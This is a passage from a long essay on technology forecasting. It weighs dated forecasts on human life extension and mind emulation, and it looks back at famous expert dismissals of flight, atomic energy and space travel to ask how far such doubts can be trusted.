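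Researchers can simulate far more of a mouse than they can scan. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese colleagues ran a model of an entire mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They had to fill in most of its wiring from averages, as Markram's team had done with the rat.

Interpretation has therefore been the main obstacle to emulating small animals. The worm is the clearest case, since researchers have had its map for forty years and more than enough computing power for most of that time. In a mouse or a person, scanning is an obstacle too. The electron microscopes took about six months to photograph the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. A human brain is about 1.2 million times larger, so it would take the same equipment about 600,000 years. A thousand times as many microscopes, each a hundred times faster, would reduce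 that to six years, which is conceivable for a very large project. No one can make a comparable estimate for interpretation, because nobody yet knows which properties of a synapse a scan would have to capture to preserve a memory.

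## The demographic and biological record on life extension

Forecasts about lifespan are easier to check than forecasts about assemblers or uploaded minds, because many governments have counted deaths by age for more than a century. Optimists and doubters have both published dated numerical forecasts, and both have made large mistakes.

People who disagree about life extension are often arguing about different things. Average life expectancy is the mean age at which newborns would die if a given year's death rates applied throughout their lives. Maximum lifespan is the greatest age anyone has reached. Treating ageing would mean slowing or repairing the bodily changes that make old people more likely to die than young ones. When doctors save more infants, average life expectancy rises, but people don't age more slowly and the record for the oldest person doesn't change.

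### Ceilings that did not hold

In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated how low the death rate in each age group could go without radical innovations. He concluded that life expectancy could not exceed 64.75 years, when the American figure was about 57. He had no data for New Zealand, where non-Maori women had already reached 65.93 in 1921.

Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, compared published ceilings on life expectancy with the highest female life expectancy of any country in each year. Swedish women held the record in 1840 with a little over 45 years, and Japanese women held it in 2002 with almost 85. Between those years, the record rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.243 years (almost three months) per year. The ceilings that had been exceeded by 2002 lasted on average only five years after publication. One came from the public-health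 researcher S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues, who wrote in 1990 that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years unless somebody found a way to control ageing. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996.

Dublin and his successors underestimated how much death rates could fall among the old. A 65-year-old Japanese woman could expect to live 13 more years in 1950 and 22 more by 2002. Over the same period, the chance that a woman of that age would live to 100 rose from less than one in 1,000 to one in 20.

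Oeppen and Vaupel suggested that the linear rise in record life expectancy might continue, which would take the record to 100 years in about 2060. They criticised official forecasters for assuming much smaller gains, and they were right about Japan. In 1997 the Japanese government forecast a life expectancy of 82.95 years for both sexes together in 2050, a level the country passed in the early 2010s.

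But the straight line has also been too optimistic so far. Japanese women's life expectancy rose by a little under three years between 2000 and 2019, when the line implied a gain of 4.6. By 2019, women in Hong Kong had overtaken them, with a life expectancy of about 88 years, but even that was about a year below the line.

### Why the gains slowed

Olshansky and his colleagues returned to the subject in 2024 with *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, which covered the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, plus Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. According to Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed with major gains implausible* (2024), life expectancy in the eight countries and Hong Kong rose by 6.5 years over the period, or about 0.22 years per year. The gains slowed in every population except South Korea and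 Hong Kong.

Olshansky's 1990 forecast was only half right, though he said in Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* that the new data confirm it. Gains in life expectancy slowed as he predicted, but he had also called an average above 85 "highly unlikely", and women in several countries have passed it.

A slowdown in these figures doesn't prove that people now alive will gain less, because no one lives a whole life under the death rates of a single year. Cohort life expectancy avoids this problem by following the people born in a particular year until they die. But most people born since the Second World War are still alive, so their cohort life expectancy depends partly on forecasts of future death rates.

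Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, forecast life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. For those born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country had risen by 0.46 years with each year of birth. At that pace, people born there in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The six forecasting methods they used gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years, 37 to 52% less, and no cohort reached a life expectancy of 100.

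Because earlier forecasters had so often been too pessimistic, five of the methods were also tested on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose life expectancy is already known. Some methods underestimated it. For the leading country, the typical error ranged from 13% to 79% of the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend, depending on the method. With the worst method, forecast error could therefore account for a large part of the apparent slowdown.

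Better evidence comes from declines in mortality that have already happened. In Switzerland, children under five account for 54% of the slowdown, and everyone under 20 for 70%. Saving a newborn can add 80 years to a life, while saving a woman of 85 adds perhaps seven. Once hardly any children die, a country can't repeat the large gains that came from saving them. When Andrade and colleagues assumed that future death rates would fall twice as fast as forecast, the Swiss gain was still only 0.32 years per cohort, compared with 0.52 for people born between 1900 and 1938.

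Estimates of how many of today's children will reach 100 depend on assumptions about future death rates. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that Olshansky and his colleagues put the average chance across the ten populations they studied at 5.1% for girls and 1.8% for boys. Statistics Sweden expects about 15% of girls and 9% of boys born in Sweden in 2024 to reach 100.

*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) provides the best grounds for optimism about average life expectancy. It compares 450 regions of Western Europe. From 1992 to the mid-2000s, life expectancy in the average region rose by about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–19 the gains had dropped to 55 and 35 days a year. But in the regions with the highest life expectancy, men gained 96 days a year in the 2010s, more than in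 the 1990s, and women gained 48, only slightly fewer than before.

Life expectancy gains slowed most in the regions where lives were shortest. The slowdown was closely linked to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which became more common in large parts of Germany and France. People who die at those ages have not reached a biological limit, so existing medicine and healthier habits could recover some of the lost progress. Men's life expectancy also stalled in several rich countries in the 1960s, then rose again once doctors learned to prevent and treat heart disease. The figures for the leading regions may be slightly inflated, since these regions include the Swiss canton of Zug and the western part of inner London, which are wealthy and may attract healthy people.

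### The oldest person

Average life expectancy kept rising after 1997, but nobody has matched the record lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who died that year at 122 years and 164 days.

In 2016 the geneticist Jan Vijg and colleagues took the lack of new longevity records as evidence of a fixed limit to human lifespan. Newman and Easteal (2017), in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, answered that the apparent limit came from uneven sample sizes, rounding errors and a mishandled logarithm. When they corrected these, they found that the limit was flexible and rising. Vijg nonetheless told Scientific American in 2024 that nobody had found flaws in his team's data.

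The biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to live to 150 had already been born. Austad says they agreed from the start that this would take a breakthrough in treating ageing. The bet therefore depends on medicine that does not yet exist, and neither the slowdown in average life expectancy gains nor Calment's long-standing longevity record can settle it.

### What escape velocity would take

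In *Escape Velocity* (2004), the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey estimated how fast death rates would have to fall to reach escape velocity. He noted that at the ages when most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. If the death rate at every age also fell by about 10% a year, medical progress would cancel the effect of growing older.

An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years of age, so it grows by a factor of 2^(1/8), or about 1.09, each year. To hold one person's risk constant, the death rate at each age must fall by about 8% a year (1 − 1/1.09). Suppose a woman of 70 has a 2% chance of dying within a year. If death rates at each age don't change, her risk will be 4% at 78 and 8% at 86. If they fall by about 8% a year, her risk will still be 2% at 86.

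The observed rate is much lower. In this simple model, an 8% drop in death rates at every age gives 71-year-olds the risk that 70-year-olds had before, which adds about one year to life expectancy. The gain of 0.22 years per year in the longest-lived countries then corresponds to death rates falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, the woman's risk doubles about every ten years instead of every eight. Death rates in old age would have to fall four times as fast, and keep falling that fast, for anyone to reach escape velocity.

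Even then, with a constant 2% annual risk of death, she would live only another 50 years on average, and would have an even chance of dying within about 34. An average of 1,000 more years requires an annual risk of 0.1%, which is typical of people in their thirties. De Grey's thousand-year lives would therefore need treatments that reverse aging in old people, rather than only halt it at 70.

De Grey proposes rejuvenation treatments. He argues that the first ones might add 30% to healthy lifespan, giving people about 20 more years in which to benefit from better ones. This argument resembles Kurzweil's claim that a new technology always takes over when an old one reaches its limits. It has the same weakness, because it depends on the second treatment arriving on time and repairing whatever the first one missed.

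In 2004 de Grey also gave a high probability that, with funding of perhaps $100 million a year, researchers would within ten years treble the remaining lifespan of mice already two-thirds of the way through life. A mouse that would normally die at three would start treatment at two and live to five. No laboratory has reported such a result, but the research did not receive that much funding either. In 2025 researchers at a Max Planck institute in Cologne extended the lives of mice by about 30% with two drugs, but they began treatment in early adulthood. De Grey's forecast for people has not failed yet, because he thought effective treatments were at least 25 years away and could take 100.

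### Kurzweil's moving date

Kurzweil has been much bolder. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to human longevity every year. He repeated the forecast in a speech at age 61 (reported in Computerworld's *Human race on the verge of a massive upgrade*), in *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan* (2024), and in a lecture that MIT News covered in October 2025.

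| Forecast made in | A year gained per year by | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2011 | People in general |
| About 2009 | About 2024 | The average person |
| 2024 | About 2030 | The most diligent and informed people |
| 2025 | About 2032 | Not specified |

The first two dates have passed without the prediction coming true. The slippage Luu noticed has continued, and by 2025 the predicted date had moved 21 years later over 24 years. The 2024 version is also harder to check, because national statistics don't show how long the most diligent people live.

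He also started from the wrong figures. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year every year, up from a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth century, and called this an exponential trend. Record life expectancy had in fact risen by a steady quarter of a year per year since 1840. According to Business Today's *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever?* (2026), he now puts the gain at about five months a year, but even the men in Bonnet and colleagues' record regions gained only about three.

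If recent discoveries don't show up in death rates because they haven't yet reached patients, as Kurzweil could argue, then his five-month figure is also a forecast and can't be used as evidence that escape velocity is near. Nor does the fact that life expectancy has exceeded predicted limits support his claim. Oeppen and Vaupel, who documented those failed predictions, wrote that modest yearly gains "will never lead to immortality".

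### The contest over de Grey's programme

De Grey calls his programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. It sorts the damage that builds up in an ageing body into seven kinds, such as harmful mutations and junk proteins inside cells, and proposes a way to repair or work around each.

In 2005 the magazine *Technology Review* offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". De Grey's Methuselah Foundation was to pay half. According to Live Science, five teams entered and three met the terms. The five judges included the genome pioneer Craig Venter; Nathan Myhrvold, formerly of Microsoft; and Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who put dates on his predictions.

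The judges announced in July 2006 that nobody had won. Myhrvold wrote that SENS occupied "a middle ground of yet-to-be-tested ideas". Venter thought the critics had not shown that SENS was unworthy of discussion, and that its supporters had not made a compelling case for it. The magazine still paid $10,000 to the biologist Preston Estep and his colleagues for the most eloquent entry, over the foundation's objections.

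Estep (2006), in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, complained that none of the judges was an expert on ageing and that they had not checked de Grey's claims. For example, de Grey had cited two charts as evidence that a change in gene activity in ageing mice slows down with age. According to Estep and his colleagues, the charts show the change increasing at every age in normal mice and levelling off only in a mutant strain.

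Both sides overstated what this contest showed. Critics had to prove that SENS did not deserve discussion, which is very hard to do for an untested plan, so their failure is not evidence that the plan would work. But Estep called SENS "pseudoscience", and that description has not held up for every part of it. One of the seven repairs was to remove cells that have stopped working but do not die, and *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* now lists this among the methods that have lengthened animals' lives. It has not yet helped people much, and a drug of this type failed in 2020 in a trial on arthritic knees.

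### What trials in people have shown

The rate of ageing can be changed in animals. Silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, and mice live longer on 20 to 30% fewer calories. But de Grey himself argued in 2004 that such gains would be proportionally smaller in people. He expected hunger to add about the same number of months to the lives of long-lived and short-lived animals, so a large percentage gain in a mouse would be tiny in a person.

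Researchers can't easily test whether a treatment extends human life, because a trial that followed people until death would take decades. They often rely instead on "ageing clocks", which estimate biological age from chemical marks on DNA, though nobody yet knows whether a treatment that slows these clocks also lengthens life. In a three-year Swiss trial of 777 people aged 70 or over, published in 2025, those who took omega-3 fatty acids aged about three to four months less than the others on several clocks.

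Another trial published in 2025, called PEARL, tested rapamycin, one of the most reliable drugs for extending life in mice. More than a hundred healthy adults took either low weekly doses of the drug or a placebo for 48 weeks. Rapamycin appeared safe but did not reduce fat around the organs, the trial's main outcome. Women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain. These results are encouraging but could be due to chance, because the researchers measured many outcomes.

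The most ambitious test is only beginning. *The 2026 Horizon of Life Extension and Mind Uploading* (dhmarks, 2026) reports that early in 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first human trial of partial reprogramming. The treatment, ER-100, switches on genes that are meant to return cells to a younger state without turning them into stem cells. The first patients have glaucoma, an eye disease that destroys the optic nerve. Restoring some of their sight would be a remarkable medical result and the first good sign that reprogramming works in people, but it would not show that the treatment is safe for the whole body.

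No treatment has yet lengthened human life by slowing ageing, but population data can't show that none ever will. William Mair, who studies ageing, makes this point in *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024). Nobody tried to slow ageing across whole populations between 1990 and 2019, so the death rates of those years show only what ordinary medicine achieved. Olshansky and his colleagues accept this in their text, where they call radical life extension implausible in this century unless someone can slow biological ageing. De Grey rightly objects that their title leaves out this condition, but it is a very large condition, and he has no human results to show that anyone will meet it.

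### Cryonics

Some people hope to wait for such treatments in cold storage. Cryonics companies cool their clients to about −196°C after legal death, using antifreeze chemicals so that tissue turns glassy instead of filling with ice. In 2018 researchers won a prize for storing a pig's brain with its synapses visibly intact, although they first fixed it with a chemical whose effects nobody can reverse. In 2023 a team in Minnesota transplanted rat kidneys that had spent up to 100 days in cold storage, and the kidneys worked. Nobody has revived a whole mammal from such temperatures or shown that a stored brain keeps its memories. Clients' brains may go without oxygen for hours before cooling starts, so they may be in far worse condition than the pig's. Future doctors would have to repair that damage and the damage from the antifreeze, and treat whatever killed the client.

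## Experts who said it could not be done

People who doubt that anyone will cure ageing or copy a mind are often told that famous doubters have been wrong before. In *Transhumanism, Technology, and Science*, the transhumanist writer Franco Cortese goes further, claiming that most of the things people once called impossible have since come into being, so regularly that it might as well be "a statistical law". He offers no statistics to support this. He does concede that doubts about a particular time frame are more credible.

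The argument usually rests on a few stories, and the best known, as usually told, exaggerate what the experts denied. In these, the astronomer Simon Newcomb dismissed the aeroplane, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy, and the astronomer Richard Woolley dismissed space travel.

### Newcomb's flying machine

Newcomb's main argument in his magazine article *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) was about size. If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice the weight. Small machines therefore have the advantage, and Newcomb expected a watchmaker to build the first successful one, which would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought a machine could carry a man only if somebody discovered "some new metal or some new force".

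Newcomb's most quoted sentence comes from his 1906 book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. He thought it as certain as any physical fact that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces would let people "fly long distances through the air". He denied that such flight was feasible with known means, but not that it was possible. Today in Science History quotes a 22 October 1903 article in which he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would reveal natural forces enabling people to fly between continents.

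The Wright brothers flew eight weeks after Newcomb's article, using wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine. They covered 24 miles in a single flight before his book came out. In 1911 Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in stages, and Scientific American's article *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reminded readers of Newcomb's sentence.

Newcomb's law about size is correct, but it applies only if the larger machine is a scaled-up copy of the smaller one. He admitted this when Alexander Graham Bell pointed it out. A builder can instead stretch cloth over a light frame and gain wing area without much extra weight. Newcomb estimated that a wing ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second, but he asked how the pilot could stop. The Wrights' machine had about five times the wing area and flew at about 45 feet per second. Newcomb also assumed that any engine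 failure would be fatal, although Otto Lilienthal had glided about two thousand times without an engine in the 1890s before the crash that killed him.

Newcomb had a stronger argument against the reply that nothing is impossible, since people have already seen many wonders. He was right that progress elsewhere doesn't show that a particular long-standing problem can be solved. His example was squaring the circle, which mathematicians attempted for thousands of years before proving it impossible. But a long record of failure is weak evidence when something relevant has just changed, and light petrol engines were then only about fifteen years old.

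### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed recent experiments at a scientific meeting in Leicester. Physicists in his laboratory had begun to split light atoms by firing protons at them. He said that one collision might release much more energy than the proton supplied, but that on average nobody could expect to gain energy this way. Anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms, he said, "was talking moonshine". *The Times* reported his remarks the next day, and Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reprints the passage.

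That was correct for proton beams. A proton accelerated through 500,000 volts could split a lithium nucleus and release about 17 million electronvolts, 34 times the proton's own energy. But only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus, so the beam used roughly three million times as much energy as it released.

Accounts of the speech differ on how much else Rutherford ruled out. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, kept only the phrase "merest moonshine". By another account, he thought it unlikely that anyone would ever control atomic energy well enough to make it commercially valuable. The online quotation collection *Ernest Rutherford* has a Canadian newspaper's version, in which he added that the knowledge might be useful some day but that there was "no indication of it yet". He may therefore have rejected one method, admitted ignorance about others, or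 doubted that any method would ever work, and only the last would have been badly wrong.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, was in London when he read about the speech. It set him thinking, and as he crossed a street that autumn, he had the idea of using neutrons, which nuclei don't repel because neutrons have no electric charge. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two would split two more nuclei, which would release four neutrons, and so on. After 80 doublings the reaction would reach about 10^24 nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

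Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He had found a possible mechanism, but he didn't know which element would work, and his first candidate, beryllium, was a mistake. Physicists realised that neutrons split uranium only in the winter of 1938–39, and the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942. The popular version, in which Szilard proved Rutherford wrong the next morning, leaves out the five years before anyone knew of a suitable material.

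According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he saw the danger of a weapon. Rutherford did fear that people would release this energy before they had learned to live in peace, according to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*. Jenkin may be right, but the remark also makes sense as Rutherford's honest opinion of proton beams. If he meant to deceive, the remark is not evidence of how well experts forecast, though it is another reason not to rely on their public statements.

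### Woolley and the price of the Moon

Around New Year 1956, when Woolley arrived at London Airport from Australia to become Astronomer Royal, reporters asked him about interplanetary travel. According to Time's *Utter Bilge?*, he called it "utter bilge" and doubted that anybody would ever put up enough money. The columnist Pharos (1956) quoted the same phrase in The Spectator on 6 January, so the quotation is almost certainly genuine. According to a reader's letter in Times Higher Education, he also thought going to the Moon would cost as much as a major war.

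His estimate of the cost was good. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion, and the Korean War had cost the United States about $30 billion. The optimists' estimates were much less accurate. Engineers whose views appeared in *Time* estimated that a Moon trip would cost $4 billion. The British Interplanetary Society, a club of space enthusiasts, published a plan in 1938 for a rocket costing up to a million pounds, according to *Operation Backfire* in the London Review of Books.

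Woolley was wrong about who would pay. In 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing, mainly to beat the Soviet Union. Britain did behave as Woolley expected. Hansard's *Space Exploration* records a minister telling Parliament in December 1961 that the likely scientific benefits would not justify the cost of putting people into space. The reporters had asked Woolley about travel to another planet, which nobody has yet done.

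Retellings have made these doubters look more foolish than they were. The claim that "space travel is bunk" is often attributed to an earlier Astronomer Royal, Harold Spencer Jones, a few weeks before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The letter in Times Higher Education traces this story to Woolley's remark of the year before. The 1953 newspaper article *Interplanetary Travel* reports that Spencer Jones had called such travel "a practical possibility". A reviewer in The Spectator (1957) compared Woolley to Newcomb, who had supposedly rejected flight as contrary to the laws of physics, though Newcomb had said nothing so strong.

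### Clarke's two failures

Arthur C. Clarke, whose own forecasts Arb Research graded, described two kinds of such mistakes in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In one kind, which he called a failure of nerve, experts have all the relevant facts but refuse to accept the conclusion those facts support. Clarke's example is Newcomb, who could have learned the basics of flight from the published work of earlier experimenters.

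In a failure of imagination, experts reason correctly from the known facts but don't allow for undiscovered ones. Clarke's examples include Rutherford and the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, scientists began to find out using the spectroscope, which spreads light into its colours and shows the lines characteristic of each element.

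Clarke concluded that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and that one who calls it impossible is "very probably wrong". He called this Clarke's Law.

Readers can check for a failure of nerve in advance by asking whether a doubter has dealt with the available evidence, as Newcomb had not dealt with Lilienthal's glides. Nobody can check in advance for a failure of imagination, because the missing fact is by definition unknown. That charge applies equally well to every doubt, including those that turn out to be correct. The graded lists of forecasts don't support Clarke's further claim that too much imagination is much rarer than too little, since Kahn and Wiener's hundred "very likely" innovations included more misses than hits.

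### Doubters who were right

Clarke's Law failed in March 1989, when Martin Fleischmann, a distinguished electrochemist in his early sixties, and his colleague Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium. Their palladium electrode absorbed the deuterium, and the jar gave off more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could explain.

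Physicists had specific reasons for doubt. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, about half of the reactions release a neutron, so one watt of fusion power should produce nearly a trillion neutrons a second. That many neutrons would have given anyone working beside the jar a deadly dose within hours. Fleischmann and Pons were in good health and reported only tens of thousands of neutrons a second. Deuterium nuclei also normally sit further apart in palladium than in ordinary deuterium gas, which doesn't fuse at any measurable rate.

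Other laboratories then repeated the experiment, and most careful attempts found neither the heat nor the neutrons. A panel advising the US Department of Energy reported that November that the evidence was not convincing. A team funded by Google tried again for several years and reported in 2019 that it had found no sign of the effect. Physicists had known since the 1950s that muons, short-lived particles related to the electron, can cause fusion at low temperatures. The doubters used measurements to dispute the claims made for this experiment, not the possibility of any low-temperature fusion.

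No law of nature ruled out nuclear-powered aircraft, but there were doubts about their weight and safety. From 1946 the United States worked on a bomber that could stay in the air for days without refuelling. Engineers ran jet engines on heat from a reactor on the ground, and a converted bomber made 47 flights carrying a working reactor, though the reactor did not drive the aircraft. The bomber's crew needed about eleven tons of shielding, and a crash could have scattered radioactive material over a wide area.

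Sceptics asked what a nuclear-powered bomber would be for. Charles Wilson, President Eisenhower's defence secretary, compared it to a big, slow marsh bird that can fly but does nothing else well. By then, tankers could refuel ordinary bombers in the air, and long-range missiles that could do the same job were on the way. Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, after 15 years and about a billion dollars. A few weeks later he asked Congress to pay for a Moon landing, which would cost 25 times as much but had no cheaper alternative.

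### What a few famous mistakes can prove

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the stories about flight and atomic energy to argue that people shouldn't bet their lives on eminent scientists' confident dismissal of a technology, though he accepts that such a dismissal is a reason to be sceptical. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier used the same cases to argue that human-level AI may arrive without clear warning. Michael Aird largely agrees with both conclusions, but in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020) he argues that the cases are weaker evidence than Ord and Yudkowsky suggest.

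Enrico Fermi told Szilard in 1939 that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and he was running the first reactor by the end of 1942. When a colleague asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said ten per cent. His forecast may not have been a mistake, since events with a ten per cent chance should happen one time in ten. Wilbur Wright said in a 1908 speech, when he was already famous, that he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The speech is the only evidence for the remark. Aird suggests that Wright may have embellished the story, or may only have been venting his frustration in 1901.

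Aird's more important objection is that Ord and Yudkowsky probably picked cases that suited their point. Kurzweil's list of mistaken doubters has the same fault. Someone who searches for experts' mistakes will find four good examples whether experts are usually wrong or almost always right.

Readers of *Failures in technology forecasting?* disputed both points in the comments. One replied that the figure of ten per cent doesn't vindicate Fermi, because most of the information he needed was not yet available, which is what makes new technology hard to forecast. Another objection was that experts who say "remote" when they mean one in ten mislead the public as badly as if they had misjudged the odds. Aird answered that asking experts for a number would partly solve this second problem.

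Another reader defended small samples, arguing that someone who has no idea what a jelly baby weighs learns a great deal from weighing one. Aird agreed, but said that a representative sample matters more. One jelly baby is informative because it comes out of the packet at random. The heaviest one from a factory would be a poor guide to the rest, and the stories of Newcomb and Rutherford are likewise famous because they are extreme.

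Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the AI scenarios, argued that even hand-picked cases count as evidence if they come from a small set. If history contains about 100 really important technologies, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons took almost everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of important technologies do so. This argument is sound, but it only covers technologies that arrived. To judge a technology that experts now dismiss, we need to know what share of dismissed technologies arrived, which can be very different. Suppose experts dismissed 40 of the 100 important technologies, along with 2,000 ideas that came to nothing. Only about 2% of the ideas they dismissed would have worked, even though they dismissed 40% of the important technologies.

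Ord's modest conclusion still holds. A few clear mistakes are enough to show that experts' dismissals are not certain to be right, and even a 2% chance matters when the danger is human extinction. But the same stories give almost no support to the argument that a cure for ageing is likely because doubters have been wrong before.

### Which grounds for doubt held up

The cases are more useful when sorted by the reason for the doubt.

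| What the doubter rejected | Main ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetual motion (the Paris Academy of Sciences, 1775) | Law of nature | Doubt held up |
| Fusion in a jar (physicists, 1989) | Known physics and failed repetitions | Doubt held up |
| Learning what stars are made of (Comte, 1835) | No known method | Wrong within about 25 years |
| An aeroplane that carries people (Newcomb, 1901) | No known material or force | Wrong within three years |
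| Power from atoms (Rutherford, 1933) | No known mechanism | Right about proton beams, wrong about atomic energy |
| A trip to the Moon (Woolley, 1956) | Cost | Right about the price, wrong that nobody would pay |
| A nuclear-powered bomber (Wilson, 1950s) | Little use for the money | Doubt held up |
| A space station within ten years (Spencer Jones, 1953) | Too little time | Doubt held up: the first went up in 1971 |

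Doubts based on a law of nature have held up when the law applied directly to the claim. Nobody has built a perpetual motion machine in the 250 years since the Paris Academy stopped examining proposals for one. Such doubts are weaker when they also depend on an assumption about design. Newcomb's law of size counted against flight only if builders kept to the same design, and Smalley's argument about fingers assumed an assembler that Drexler had not proposed.

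Doubts based on the lack of a known mechanism had the worst record. Dreyfus's wider claims about computers were also of this kind, as were the ceilings on life expectancy set by forecasters who saw no way for death rates in old age to fall much further. In *Technology Forecasting*, the essayist Gwern explains that such doubts go wrong because pessimists show that one route to a technology is blocked, when a single open route is enough. For example, Rutherford was right that protons were a poor way to get energy from atoms, but reactors use neutrons.

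Optimists can also read too much into the number of possible routes. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give a combined chance of only about 10%. If all ten depend on the same missing piece of knowledge, the total may be barely above 1%. The lack of a known mechanism is therefore a good reason to doubt an early date, though a poor reason to say "never". Even in Rutherford's case, which people tell as a story about speed, nine years passed before the first reactor ran, although a world war sped up the work.

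Someone who doubts a technology because of its cost is forecasting both its price and how much somebody will want the result. Engineers and scientists have some skill at forecasting price. Demand depends on politics and rival products, and Woolley's knowledge of astronomy gave him no advantage in predicting it.

Doubts about timing are the most modest, because they allow that the technology may come later. Brooks's forecasts about robots have mostly held up for this reason. Such doubts can still be badly wrong. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903.

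### A fair sample of doubts

In *Futurism's Track Record* (2014), written before his study of graded forecasts, Muehlhauser gave his impressions from tracking down many old predictions and reading histories of invention. He thought educated opinion nearly always greatly underestimates what will become feasible. In his view, futurists judge feasibility far better, as long as they don't contradict known physics, but they often expect things too soon. He also thought that futurists, like everyone else, are poor at predicting social consequences and which inventions will sell. He said a systematic survey would be valuable but expensive.

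Feasibility claims also have an advantage over dated claims because they have no deadline, so success can confirm them while failure only leaves them open. Muehlhauser judged open cases by which way informed opinion was moving. He noted that few intellectuals in 1955 thought human-level AI feasible and many more did by 2014. Events since then have supported him on AI. As a general method, however, this uses educated opinion to grade futurists after finding that educated opinion is usually wrong about feasibility.

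To sample impossibility claims fairly, researchers would choose a source before they knew the outcomes, such as every issue of an engineering journal from 1900 to 1970. They would collect every statement that a technology could not or would not exist, including those about machines that nobody remembers. For each, they would record what the expert denied, on what grounds and how confidently. Then they would check whether anyone had built the thing within, say, 50 years, because a claim of "never" has no natural date for grading. They would also need an equal number of claims from the same source that something could be done, to compare doubters with believers.

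Nobody appears to have built such a sample. Kokotajlo suggested taking a list of sudden technological jumps compiled by AI Impacts, a research group he had worked with, and checking how much each one surprised experts at the time. AI Impacts chose the jumps by how sharply they broke with past trends, so the list is less biased than a collection of famous blunders. But every technology on it succeeded, so it can't show how often doubters were right. Oeppen and Vaupel's published ceilings on life expectancy and Brooks's dated predictions come closer to what is needed, but the ceilings cover only one question and the predictions come from only one doubter.

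## What simple feasibility arguments leave out

Optimists can argue from physics, without citing mistaken experts, that no law of nature forbids a technology, so people will build it, perhaps soon. Cortese even writes that there is no reason to doubt the eventual feasibility of anything. The argument from physics goes from whether a technology is possible to when it will exist, and leaves out the work in between. Someone has to find a route from present tools to the finished machine, get parts that work separately to work together, and make the result affordable at full size. Physical experiments also take time, regulators may object, and customers may not want the product.

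In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Nordmann complains that writers on nanotechnology treat whatever is physically possible as something people can build. According to Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, he also said in a talk that it is too much to ask citizens to believe that people will soon "engineer everything that does not contradict outright a few laws of nature".

Nordmann compares this with a complaint by the logician Alasdair Urquhart that philosophers of mind reason about imaginary machines without asking how big they would be. For example, a table listing a sensible reply to every possible conversation would pass the Turing test, but it would be too big to build. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 different strings of a hundred words, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

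### What a living example proves

Advocates often strengthen the argument with an existence proof, an example that already exists in nature or a laboratory. Birds showed that something heavier than air can fly. Cells contain molecular machinery that copies itself, and a human brain thinks on about 20 watts. Such an example shows that something is possible better than any calculation can, because a calculation may leave out an unknown physical law. It also shows how much energy and material is enough for at least one version.

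An example from nature shows that a result is possible, but not that people can produce it by other means. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, so being a mammal doesn't rule out such a lifespan. But a whale has the genes for it from conception, while a doctor trying to give a sixty-year-old the same lifespan would be treating someone who never had them.

A living example also shows that a result is possible without showing how to achieve it. Bacteria in the roots of beans turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, which feeds the plant, at ordinary temperatures. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated a different method of making ammonia from nitrogen, but it required temperatures of hundreds of degrees and nearly 200 times atmospheric pressure. Factories still use heat and high pressure.

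An existing example is stronger evidence for a proposal when the two are more alike. A living cell is good evidence that soft machines can work in water, but much weaker evidence that Drexler's diamond machinery could work in a vacuum. No example from biology supports a predicted date for a technology, since evolution took more than three billion years to produce a human brain.

### O'Neill's colony

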